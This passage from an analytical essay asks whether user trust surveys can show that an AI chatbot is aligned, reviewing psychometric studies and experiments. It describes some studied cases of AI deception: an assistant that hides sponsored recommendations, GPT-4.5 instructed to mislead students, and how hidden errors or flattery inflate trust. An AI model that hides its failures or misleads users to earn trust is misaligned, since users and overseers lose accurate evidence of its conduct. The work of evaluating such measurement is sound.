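The Jian scale may also overstate people's trust in a system. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The layout gives some grounds for concern, because the five distrust statements come first, so every respondent considers deception and harm before reliability, and the trust statements outnumber them. Someone who answers 7 to every statement without reading gets a combined score of 4.5 instead of the neutral 4.

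A bias that adds the same amount to every score cancels out when a company compares two surveys that used the same form, but it remains when the company calls 5.4 out of 7 a high level of trust or compares its result with a rival's from a different questionnaire.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they borrow, often by changing the name of the thing being rated. They themselves replaced "system" with "AI", and they warn that terminology affects how people judge a technology. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers have used the Jian scale, notes that altering the components of a validated measure can easily undermine it. A one-word change may be harmless, but a company that deletes the statements on deception because they might alarm its customers has a new questionnaire and can't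 rely on the old one's validation.

Choosing another established scale can change the result too. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) used data from earlier experiments to compare the Jian scale with one by Chancey and colleagues. The Chancey scale adapts Madsen and Gregor's older questionnaire to Lee and See's three grounds for trust in machines. The Jian and Chancey scales were only weakly related, although both are supposed to measure trust in automation. In the preprint by Scharowski and colleagues, by contrast, trust on the Jian scale correlated at 0.93 with trust on Hoffman and colleagues' scale. But Hoffman and colleagues drew on the Jian scale for theirs, so one would expect the two to agree closely.

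The structure of trust also seems to vary with the questionnaire. The Jian scale splits into trust and distrust, and the Chancey scale into performance, process and purpose. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) started with 33 items and found a cognitive factor and an affective, or emotional, one, with alphas of 0.98 and 0.96. That scale uses pairs of opposite adjectives, and respondents mark a point between them. This format can hardly measure trust and distrust separately, because moving towards one adjective means moving away from the other. A factor analysis can only group the items in the questionnaire, so a finding that trust has two dimensions partly reflects the choice of items.

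*Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* explains that researchers should establish that people in each group interpret the concept in the same way before comparing the groups' averages. In their preprint, Scharowski and colleagues analysed the four videos separately and found that the two-factor model fit adequately only for the failing chatbot. The scale may therefore not mean quite the same thing to people who have seen a good system as to people who have seen a bad one, and anyone looking for misalignment would want to compare those two groups.

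There is even less evidence across cultures. Scharowski and colleagues tested only Americans. The participants in the Chinese study were mostly young and well educated, and finding two factors in China doesn't establish that a 5 there represents the same level of trust as a 5 in the United States. Those participants also completed the scale only once, although the paper recommends testing the same people again.

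### A questionnaire for laypeople

Another approach is to write a new scale instead of adapting one written for industrial machinery. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) did this in *Human and AI Trust* for people with no expertise in AI, using medical systems that assess cancer risk as their example. They took six factors from earlier research and added two, user autonomy and the credibility of the institution behind the system, after talking to a focus group. Seven experts helped them narrow 40 statements to 16, two for each factor. Then 300 people watched a two-minute video of a health app and rated it.

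This work is much more careful than the original Jian study, and the eight-factor model fits well, with an RMSEA of 0.046 and a CFI of 0.987. But the scale probably measures fewer than eight things. The reliability and helpfulness factors correlate at 0.94, so people hardly distinguish them, and four other pairs of factors also overlap too much. The scale still probably measures more than one thing, because a single-factor model fits badly, with an RMSEA of 0.138, despite an alpha of 0.95 for all 16 items.

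Larasati and colleagues also provide a rare measure of stability. When the same people answered twice, 30 minutes to an hour apart, the agreement between their ratings was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. This may overstate the scale's stability because people can remember some of their answers for an hour, and the researchers recommend a gap of one to seven days in future. If the figure held for the company's survey and users' scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, one user's score would typically shift by nearly a point between sittings through chance alone. That is more than the company's whole rise of 0.6, so random noise is a serious problem for judging one person's trust. It is a minor problem for a large survey, because across 1,000 users the chance variation in the average change would be only about 0.03.

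The researchers asked nine laypeople to explain the draft statements in their own words. One statement said that the system uses "appropriate methods". Some took this to mean ethical methods, others the methods a human professional would use, and others whatever gets the job done. One interpretation involved taking data without the user's permission. The final version still uses the word "appropriate", so when two people agree with the statement, one may be vouching for the system's ethics and the other for its efficiency.

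The scale also replaces benevolence with helpfulness, defined as effective and responsive help, because Larasati and colleagues reason that technology has no wants or intentions. This avoids asking people to speculate about a machine's motives, but it removes the question closest to alignment. A system can be very responsive while flattering its users or serving someone else's interests.

The researchers also compared the scale with a single question about trust. All eight factors correlated with the answer, from 0.58 for understanding the system to 0.85 for faith in it. One of the faith items is a statement that the respondent believes the system over herself when she is unsure of a result. When the researchers used all 16 items together to predict the single rating, only the two faith items and one about institutional credibility contributed significantly. They concluded that the results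 did not support the scale's predictive validity, and suggested comparing it with behaviour instead. The pattern is discouraging for anyone interested in alignment, because what people call trust was tied most closely to their willingness to defer to the system and least closely to their sense of understanding it.

### A well-measured opinion can still be wrong

More reliable questionnaires do have some value as evidence, because random error limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. In classical test theory, the limit is the square root of the score's reliability. If we take alpha as the reliability, the limit is 0.82 for the three-item example and 0.94 for the twelve-item one. A scale with a lot of random error could not be good evidence of alignment even if users were excellent judges of it.

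But the limit is only a maximum, and these statistics don't show how close a score comes to it. Alpha, factor loadings and fit are all calculated from people's answers, so if an honest system and a dishonest one would get the same answers, as in the bookkeeper's case, they would also get the same figures. Psychologists could build an excellent questionnaire on belief in astrology, with high alpha, a clean factor structure and stable scores over several months. It would accurately measure who believes in astrology, but a high average score would not be evidence that astrology is true.

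The researchers in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment knew which chatbot in the videos was wrong, so they could check the ratings against a fact about the system. The scale passed that test, but any adult could have spotted the errors. In the earlier four-link example, the correlation between the system's dispositions and the final ratings was 0.05 because the dispositions left so few visible cues. A perfect questionnaire would strengthen the last link from 0.8 to 1, which would raise the overall correlation only to 0.06.

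## Experiments that vary how good the system is

A researcher who controls the quality of a system can check whether trust scores change with it. This is close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose for warranted trust, and it has produced the best evidence for trust scales. In most of these experiments, people gave clearly higher scores to the better system.

### Reading about good and bad systems

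McGrath and colleagues ran four such experiments to validate the Jian scale and its three-item short form, the S-TIAS. In the first, 270 people in the United States each read a short vignette about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. Half read that the system had performed well and half that it had performed badly. For example, the phone assistant either found the reader a satisfactory plan or recommended one with poor reception and too little data, which the reader was stuck with for six months.

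The second experiment, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity instead of its performance and replaced the medical app with one for booking flights. The third and fourth used the phone assistant again, with about 180 people each. Half of the people in each experiment completed the full scale and half completed the S-TIAS. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

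| What varied | System | Scale | Bad version | Good version | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Car | Full | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 |
| Performance | Phone assistant | Full | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 |
| Performance | Medical app | Full | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 |
| Integrity | Car | Full | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.6 |
| Integrity | Phone assistant | Full | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.5 |
| Integrity | Flight booking | Full | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 |
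| Performance, repeated | Phone assistant | Full | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Performance, repeated | Phone assistant | S-TIAS | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity, repeated | Phone assistant | Full | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Integrity, repeated | Phone assistant | S-TIAS | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

These effects are very large. With a d of 1.6, the average reader of the good version gives a higher score than about 95% of those who read the bad version. In the first integrity experiment, if scores follow a bell curve, about 90% of people who read about the honest phone assistant would score it above 4, compared with 12% of those who read about the dishonest one. A single score above 4 would therefore have a likelihood ratio of nearly 8 in favour of honesty, compared with 2.67 in the invented case most favourable to the company.

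The scores also predicted people's stated intention to follow the system's recommendations. McGrath and colleagues found that age, gender, education, general tendencies to trust people and machines, and the version of the vignette people read together explained between 32% and 64% of the variation in intention. Adding the trust score raised that to between 70% and 88%. The short form predicted intention at least as well as the full one. However, people reported their trust and their intentions minutes apart after reading the same paragraph, so a close match is not surprising. Intentions may also differ from behaviour, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, and trust ratings respond to accuracy about twice as fast as reliance does.

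The factor analyses again separated trust from distrust, with the item "wary" loading on both. The better of the two models had a high RMSEA of 0.09. McGrath and colleagues still defend the single combined score because its alpha is high, but a scale with two factors can also have a high alpha.

Scores for the good systems depended considerably on who was answering. In the first two experiments, these scores correlated with people's general tendency to trust machines, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.67. Two equally good products could therefore get different scores if one product's customers were more inclined to trust machines.

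### What the readers knew

The integrity results show lower trust in a system that serves someone else's interests, which seems to be the evidence the company needs. However, the phone assistant vignettes disclose whether sponsorship affected the recommendation. The low-integrity version explains that companies had paid to appear at the top of the list, that better plans were on the second page, that the reader was "not told that the first results were sponsored", and that the plan she chose was more expensive than she needed. The high-integrity version states that sponsorship did not affect the recommendation.

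A real customer of the dishonest assistant would know almost none of this. She would see a list of plans, choose the top one and perhaps be happy with it. The vignettes therefore skip the step in which users infer a system's qualities from cues. They show that people trust a system less once they learn that it has misled them, and that the scale registers the change. A company could use the same method to find out whether customers would consider some practice a betrayal, but not whether they would notice the practice themselves.

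In the low-integrity story, the reader also pays too much, so some of the fall in trust may be a reaction to the price rather than the concealment. A version in which the assistant hid the sponsorship but happened to recommend the best plan would separate the two effects.

None of the three S-TIAS items mentions integrity, yet scores fell about as far for the dishonest assistant as for the incompetent one. McGrath and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the short form can detect violations of integrity. It also suggests that the score reflects a general opinion of the assistant, which falls after any kind of bad news. An analyst who saw only a score of 2.9 could not tell whether the assistant was dishonest or bad at choosing phone plans.

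### Learning accuracy from experience

In other experiments, people have to find out for themselves how accurate a system is. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people 150 pictures and then tested their memory 40 times. Each time, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then saw whether that choice was correct and rated their trust on a slider. The aid was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

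| Accuracy of the aid | Trust slider after the last trial | Jian scale afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 |

Both measures, shown here out of 100, rise with accuracy. Yang and colleagues report a regression coefficient of 0.77 for the effect of accuracy on the Jian score. Judging by the differences between the groups, this is in raw units, so each extra percentage point of accuracy added about 0.77 points to the score. The coefficient for people's general propensity to trust machines was 0.37. By these figures, switching to users who scored 21 points higher on propensity would raise the Jian score about as much as making the aid ten percentage points more accurate.

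This is better evidence than the vignettes, because nobody told the participants which aid was good. The difference in Jian scores between the 70% and 90% groups is about 0.8 standard deviations, roughly half the smallest effect in the vignette experiments. A random user from the 90% group has about a 72% chance of giving a higher score than a random user from the 70% group. Averaging over many users would make the difference much clearer.

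In the slider ratings, a correct recommendation raised trust in the aid by between 1.2 and 1.9 points on average, while a wrong one lowered it by between 3.7 and 5.0. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant gave up a correct answer to follow it than when she ignored it and answered correctly. Yang and colleagues call this finding "disconcerting", because the outcome depends on more than the quality of the advice.

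This kind of learning depends on feedback. Strickland (2024) describes learning a system's accuracy as repeatedly observing whether its decisions were correct. In the memory task, there were only two pictures, so the result on the screen always showed whether the aid had been right.

Suppose the screen had instead shown half of the aid's errors as successes. In the experiment, a success added roughly 1.6 points of trust on average, and an error removed roughly 4.3. At those rates, an aid that is 70% accurate would lose about 0.2 points per trial on average if users saw every error. With half its errors shown as successes, it would seem 85% accurate and gain about 0.7 points per trial. That is not far below the 1.0 points that a 90% accurate aid would gain with every error visible. These gains couldn't continue indefinitely, because trust levels off with repeated use.

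### Systems that improve or get worse

The company in the original example wants to interpret a change in trust over time. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trust follows a system's accuracy as it changes. People identified the dominant colour in an image over 300 trials, with advice from an automated system. For one group, the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, and trust fell too. For another group, accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, but trust still fell. In a second experiment, accuracy rose from 70% to 100%, and trust increased.

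So a trust score can move in the wrong direction even when only accuracy is at issue and people have hundreds of chances to observe it. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty regaining trust after they have used a very inaccurate system. For the company, a flat or falling score among long-standing customers is therefore weak evidence that an update made the chatbot worse. Surveying new customers, who have no bad memories of the old version, might be better.

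People also tend to judge too early. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual reality study, participants formed opinions of a robot's accuracy before they had enough evidence. Five correct answers in a row are not enough to show that a system is highly accurate, because a system that is right 70% of the time will produce such a run in 17% of attempts, compared with 59% for one that is right 90% of the time. People also differ in how they learn from experience. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) presents a model for identifying people whose trust may not follow the Bayesian pattern, in which each new experience shifts trust in proportion to the evidence it provides.

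### Varying an agent's values

Accuracy is only loosely related to alignment, so experiments that vary what an agent values are more relevant. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) used a standard questionnaire to have 89 people rank ten personal values, such as security, benevolence and achievement. Each participant then met five chatbot agents that gave advice on rescuing a hostage. All five reported the same traces of gunpowder and recommended the same protective gear, but their advice promoted different values. The first agent promoted the participant's top two values, the second promoted the next two, and so on.

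The manipulation failed because participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first, so the researchers set aside their five categories and analysed perceived similarity instead. Perceived similarity correlated with trust at 0.46, and over 72% of participants chose to take along the agent they had ranked highest on both. But each participant gave both ratings about the same message, so someone who liked an agent's advice might well have rated it higher on both.

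The failure is informative because these agents stated their values openly. One that promoted security, for example, urged participants to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper over to the police. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that some participants saw values in the advice that the researchers hadn't intended, and that a general ranking of values may not show what matters to someone in a hostage crisis. If the second explanation is right, the experiment matched participants with agents on the wrong values, and they didn't misjudge the agents. Either way, the agents were scripts with no goals of their own, so the study tested reactions to stated values.

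Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, came closer to varying alignment itself. In a computer game, students searched 40 buildings where gunmen might be hiding. Before each search, a robot adviser recommended either going straight in, which was fast but risky, or sending an armoured robot first, which was safe but took about 15 seconds. Each student played three missions with three advisers. Two had fixed priorities between safety and speed, and the third learned the student's priorities from her choices and adopted them. Nobody told the students which adviser they had.

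In the experiment where the advisers started without a good estimate of people's priorities, the 24 students trusted the adaptive one far more, giving it an average of 60.6 out of 100 on a nine-item trust questionnaire, compared with 34.5 and 35.0 for the other two. In the other experiment, all three advisers started with priorities close to those of the 30 participants, and trust did not differ significantly. Scores were higher where priorities matched and about equal where there was little mismatch to correct, as expected from a good measure of alignment. These results are probably the most encouraging for trust scales of all these experiments.

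But the priorities were unusually easy to see, because the students could compare each recommendation with what they would have done and then learned whether there was a gunman in the building. With the adaptive adviser, they made the recommended choice 35.6 times out of 40 on average, compared with about 28 times with the other advisers. The researchers suspect that this agreement raised trust. The students felt that they had done better, but the team's results did not improve significantly, even though the measure of performance weighted safety and speed by each student's own stated priorities.

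Matching priorities might not earn trust if people judge advice by how it turns out. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the same game with artificial players whose trust follows a simple rule:

expected trust = α / (α + β)

Here α grows whenever a recommendation turns out at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by the player's own priorities, and β grows whenever it turns out worse. Suppose a very cautious player faces gunmen in 30% of buildings, and successes and failures count equally. A reckless adviser that always recommends going straight in will look right 70% of the time, so expected trust will approach 0.7. A cautious adviser that always recommends sending the armoured robot shares the player's priorities, but it will look right only 30% of the time, so expected trust will approach 0.3.

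The full simulations, in which the advisers also used scans of each building, showed similar patterns. Misaligned advisers kept high trust when threats were uncommon but lost it when threats were common. When player and adviser were both extremely cautious, trust was generally very low. Simulations can't establish how people behave, but the participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment did forgive errors that caused no harm. A system that takes risks its users would reject may get high trust scores until one of those risks causes harm.

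Later work still relies on values that people can observe or infer from behaviour. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) sets out an experiment on whether people conform more to robots that act with awareness of human values, and includes a check that participants can tell these robots from others. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) found higher trust between simulated agents with similar values, but the agents doing the trusting were language models, as were the agents they trusted.

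*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that asks about alignment directly. Its 13 statements cover whether a system understands what matters to the user and whether its actions reflect that. To test them, the researchers showed each participant one of two videos, filmed from inside an autonomous car turning left across traffic. In one, the car waited for oncoming vehicles to stop, and in the other it took a risk. Ratings of whether the car's actions reflected the viewer's values differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between the videos. Viewers had to infer the car's priorities, but they could see the relevant behaviour.

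The second pair of examples shows how easily people can mistake competence for alignment. A travel agent chatbot planned a budget trip to London, and the supposedly less aligned version chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Most people would call the wrong city a misunderstanding rather than a difference in values. On an index that corrects for random error, perceived alignment also overlapped more with the system's perceived competence (0.76) than with its developers' perceived intentions (0.48). Hegemann and colleagues call their subject perceived value alignment because users have no access to a system's internal objectives. A developer who cited such ratings as proof that a system is aligned would be making a very different claim.

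### Rare and hidden failures

The experiments suggest that trust scores reflect more than mood. People generally trust a better system more when they can see how well it works, and their ratings can reflect its integrity and shared priorities as well as its accuracy. If an update halved a chatbot's obvious mistakes and trust then rose, the drop in mistakes would be a plausible explanation.

But the failures in these experiments were frequent and easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues' aids were wrong in at least one trial in ten, and the screen showed every error. An aid that failed only once in 200 trials, like the bookkeeper's system, would have looked perfect to most participants.

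Testing trust scales on hidden failures would require a different design. McGrath and colleagues' phone-plan experiment could add a third group who read only what the dishonest assistant's customer would have known, which is that the assistant showed her a list of plans and she chose the top one. If this group trusted the assistant as much as people who read a matching account of the honest assistant, the likelihood ratio for honesty would fall from nearly 8 to about 1.

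## Studies that compare stated trust with behaviour

In the vignette experiments, trust scores closely matched people's stated intention to follow a system's advice, but they match people's recorded behaviour much less closely. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and reliance on it, which they call dependence. They concluded that people who trust automation more don't necessarily rely on it more. A company's usage figures may therefore not support its trust score, and it would be hard to tell which was misleading.

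### A correlation of about 0.15

Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the individual results from an earlier version of the review, which forms its first chapter. This version covered articles that measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by what people did, such as switching a system on or agreeing with its alarms. The average correlation between trust and reliance, weighted by sample size, was 0.15, so differences in trust would account for about 2% of the variation in reliance. The individual correlations ranged from -0.23 to 0.71.

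The dissertation's discussion gives the average correlation as 0.13, but the 25 correlations in the table average 0.165 when weighted by the number of people and 0.145 when unweighted. Many of the 25 aren't independent. One sample of 98 people appears four times, and a single paper supplies about half of the total weight. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from six people, too few to distinguish it from zero, and the same paper contributes a correlation of -0.16 from six people. Patton notes that another paper reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one, which may skew the average slightly. These problems make the average's second decimal place meaningless, but they probably don't hide a strong relationship.

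Patton found a somewhat closer link between trust and monitoring. People who trusted a system more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of -0.31. The average weakens to -0.14 when it includes a study in which people had to click to see extra information, which takes more effort than a glance. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but the -0.31 average is based on only three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from a study of six. Monitoring also has causes other than trust. In an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues that she describes, people looked at the automated task less as their workload increased, even though their trust had fallen.

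All these correlations compare one person with another. When researchers make a system more accurate, trust and reliance usually both rise, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. A company that uses a higher trust score to predict heavier use will probably overestimate the increase.

### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, compared Jian scale scores with the behaviour of 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four simulated trials of about five minutes, in which they had to monitor systems, answer communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any task to an automated system at any time, and the software prompted them to do so if their performance dropped. The system was 70% accurate in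 two trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators completed the Jian scale after each trial.

Aviators' scores on the Jian trust scale did not significantly predict how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted or whether they followed the prompts. A separate questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation predicted their Jian scores but not these behaviours. The type of task mattered much more. Over the 68 trials, aviators handed over resource management unprompted in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

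The aviators used the 70% and 90% accurate versions about equally, so how much they used the system was a poor guide to its quality. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both versions seemed good enough to people doing four things at once.

The report concludes that stated trust and use were unrelated, but a sample of 17 people is too small to support that conclusion. Even if the correlation in a sample of that size were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.48 to 0.48, so the result is compatible with Patton's average and with a correlation three times as large. Researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. This calculation treats each aviator as one data point. Having four trials from each aviator gives the study somewhat more power to detect changes within a person, but it is still weak evidence that no relationship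 exists.

### Choosing an adviser and using the advice

Research on financial advice has used larger samples and given participants a monetary incentive. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a 2023 poster by Musso and Kappes, describes two investment studies, with 138 and 578 participants, that examined whether people who prefer human advisers use AI advice less.

In each of 32 or 26 rounds, participants chose an investment, received advice from an AI system or a human, and then made a final choice. The measure of reliance was the weight of advice, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, define as follows:

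weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Participants in the first study gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, which is higher than the 0.3 that Love and colleagues describe as typical of such research. A weight of 0.43 means that someone who first invests £100 and is advised to invest £200 settles on £143. Very different habits can produce the same average, since a person who adopts the advice completely in 43% of rounds and ignores it in the rest also has an average weight of 0.43.

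Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for AI, 50 meant indifference and 100 meant a strong preference for a human. But they gave AI and human advice about the same weight. People with strong preferences did take more notice of the adviser they favoured, and Musso's 2024 abstract of the same title also reports this. Participants' intention to take advice from a particular source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. This makes sense because a preference is a comparison, and someone who would rather consult a human may still think the AI system's advice is worth taking when it is the only advice on offer. Because preferences are comparisons, these two studies also don't directly test trust scales, which measure trust in one system at a time.

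*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found a similar split in three incentivised experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) similarly found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found language models equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas.

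Stated attitudes may therefore affect which adviser people choose more than how they respond to advice they have already received. If so, a company with a low trust score could lose some customers while the rest remain just as open to influence. Distrust would then do little to protect people who keep using a misaligned system.

### Where stated trust does predict reliance

Some studies have found a closer relationship. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes the correlation between trust and reliance as generally positive but varying widely in strength.

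In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the system's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. But the study also reports negative correlations, between -0.17 and -0.35, in all three groups it lists. This can happen when the groups have very different averages, but it is odd enough that the overall figure needs caution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports identical numbers but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust, and says it comes from a "trust and belief intention scale". If some of the questions asked whether people intended to believe the system, a correlation with following its advice would be less surprising.

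Whether stated trust predicts behaviour may also depend on the type of trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a chatbot. After allowing for people's initial opinions, only trust in its competence significantly predicted reliance. The effect was small, with a one standard deviation increase in competence trust associated with a 0.21 standard deviation increase in reliance. People apparently act on how competent they think a system is, while their view of its motives, which is closer to alignment, may have little effect on what they do. If so, comparing trust scores with behaviour would not show whether the scores for motives were accurate.

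### Why trust and reliance come apart

Workload is one reason stated trust and behaviour can differ. Patton argues that a very difficult task almost forces people to depend on automation to keep performing acceptably, whatever they think of it. The aviators' response to prompts fits this explanation, although the few experiments in her review that varied workload gave inconsistent results for trust and reliance.

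People also compare the system with themselves. In a model by Gao and Lee that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, the preference for using automation equals trust in the automation minus confidence in one's own ability to do the task. For example, on ten-point scales, a novice with a trust of 5 and a self-confidence of 3 would score +2 and tend to use the system. An expert with a trust of 7 and a self-confidence of 9 would score -2 and tend to work alone, despite trusting the system more than the novice does. Patton's own experiments support this idea, because people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

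Self-confidence probably explains some of the results in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student's original answer.

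The table shows how often the assistant changed the student's mind in that last conversation, and the average ratings, from 1 to 7, that students gave afterwards. They rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, and how likely it was that any false statements were honest errors or deliberate attempts to mislead.

| First four answers | Adopted the assistant's fifth answer | Would follow its advice | Honest errors | Deliberately misleading |
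|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 95% | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Half correct | 80% | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| All wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Even an adviser people distrust can sway them when they have little idea of the answer themselves. Students who had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row said they were unlikely to follow its advice, but 61% of them had adopted its latest answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because students had been very unsure of their original answer to the fifth question, with average confidence of 21%, compared with 91% for the first four. In a later experiment, where students had answered the last question correctly and confidently, they changed only 21% of their answers after advice from an assistant with the same bad record.

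The last two columns suggest another limit on what users can report. The assistant had instructions to mislead, and students in the third group noticed that it was often wrong, but they considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. A low trust rating from these students would have been a good sign that something was wrong with the assistant, but it would not have shown whether the assistant was deceiving them or just making mistakes.

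People may also rely on a system because the alternatives are worse. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants and other experts more than AI, but avoided asking them for help because they feared judgement or didn't want to be a nuisance. AI was available at any hour and let them make mistakes in private. One student said that AI was terrible at maths, but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another knew that AI makes mistakes and admitted using it more than was probably wise.

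The interviews suggest reasons but are weak evidence of how common those reasons are. All eight students were volunteers from one field, and they described their reliance on the system without being observed, so the study compares two kinds of self-report. Still, its explanation is plausible for many chatbot users, including people who can't afford a lawyer or get a doctor's appointment. Heavy use by such people is very weak evidence of how much they trust the system.

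Effort has a similar effect. A user who doubts a chatbot may still accept its summary of a long document because the only way to check it is to read the document. Trust and reliance also differ in scope. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broader impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. A single trust rating is therefore weak evidence of whether someone will accept a particular answer.

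### Differences between people and changes within them

Stated trust and behaviour can be weakly correlated across people even when they are strongly related within each person. Suppose an update makes a chatbot more accurate, and two colleagues rate their trust before and after it.

| | Trust before | Share of work done with the chatbot before | Trust after | Share of work done with the chatbot after |
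|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3 | 60% | 5 | 80% |
| Expert | 5 | 40% | 7 | 60% |

Each person's use of the chatbot rises with their trust in it. But in both surveys, the expert trusts the chatbot more than the other person does and uses it less, because the expert needs it less. A researcher who surveyed them only once would find a negative relationship between trust and use. Jones and colleagues' results are somewhat similar. The three groups rank in the same order on ratings and on behaviour, even though many individuals' behaviour did not match what they said.

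This distinction helps the company a little. Its claim is about a change in the average score, and a low correlation across individuals doesn't show that the change is unrelated to behaviour. The low correlation matters more if the company wants to know which customers depend too heavily on the chatbot, because some of them may give it the lowest scores, like the students who used AI despite their doubts.

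### Allowing for measurement error

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability again means the consistency of the scores:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of trust score × reliability of behavioural measure)

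If the trust scale has a reliability of 0.9 and the measure of behaviour, which often depends on a small number of decisions, has a reliability of 0.7, Patton's correlation of 0.15 rises to 0.19 after correction for measurement error. The correction divides 0.15 by 0.79, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Trust would then account for a little under 4% of the variation in reliance instead of about 2%. Measurement error could explain the whole gap between trust and reliance only if the measures were extremely unreliable. With the same trust scale, the reliability of the behavioural measure would have to be as low as 0.1 for the true correlation to be 0.5.

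The correction doesn't account for everything that could weaken the correlation. If everyone in a study spends half an hour with the same well-behaved system, their trust may hardly differ, and small differences can't predict much. Trust might be more closely related to reliance among a company's customers, whose experiences vary more. But customers also differ more in their workloads and their alternatives to the system, which could weaken the relationship.

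### Trust as an attitude

Defenders of trust scales can reply that the scales are meant to measure an attitude, which can be measured accurately even if it doesn't match behaviour. Someone may distrust the only airline that serves her town and still fly with it every month. A questionnaire that records her distrust is accurate, and the airline couldn't learn about that distrust from its ticket sales. Lee and See's definition supports this reply because it says trust leads to reliance only when circumstances allow. The reply is harder to defend under Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Under that definition, people who keep refusing to depend on a system, even when it would be easy to do so, probably don't trust it, whatever they write on a form.

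If a gap between trust and use isn't evidence against the scale, as these defenders argue, then a match between them is at most weak evidence for it, and the company can't cite heavy use of its chatbot to confirm the trust score. The score then measures users' attitudes, and any claim that those attitudes reflect the chatbot's alignment needs separate evidence about the chatbot.

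## Experiments that raise trust without improving the system

Trust scores usually rise when a system visibly improves. To test whether they also rise when it hasn't improved or has got worse, researchers have changed how much a chatbot agrees with people, how it talks and which product it promotes, without changing its abilities.

### Flattery raises moral trust too

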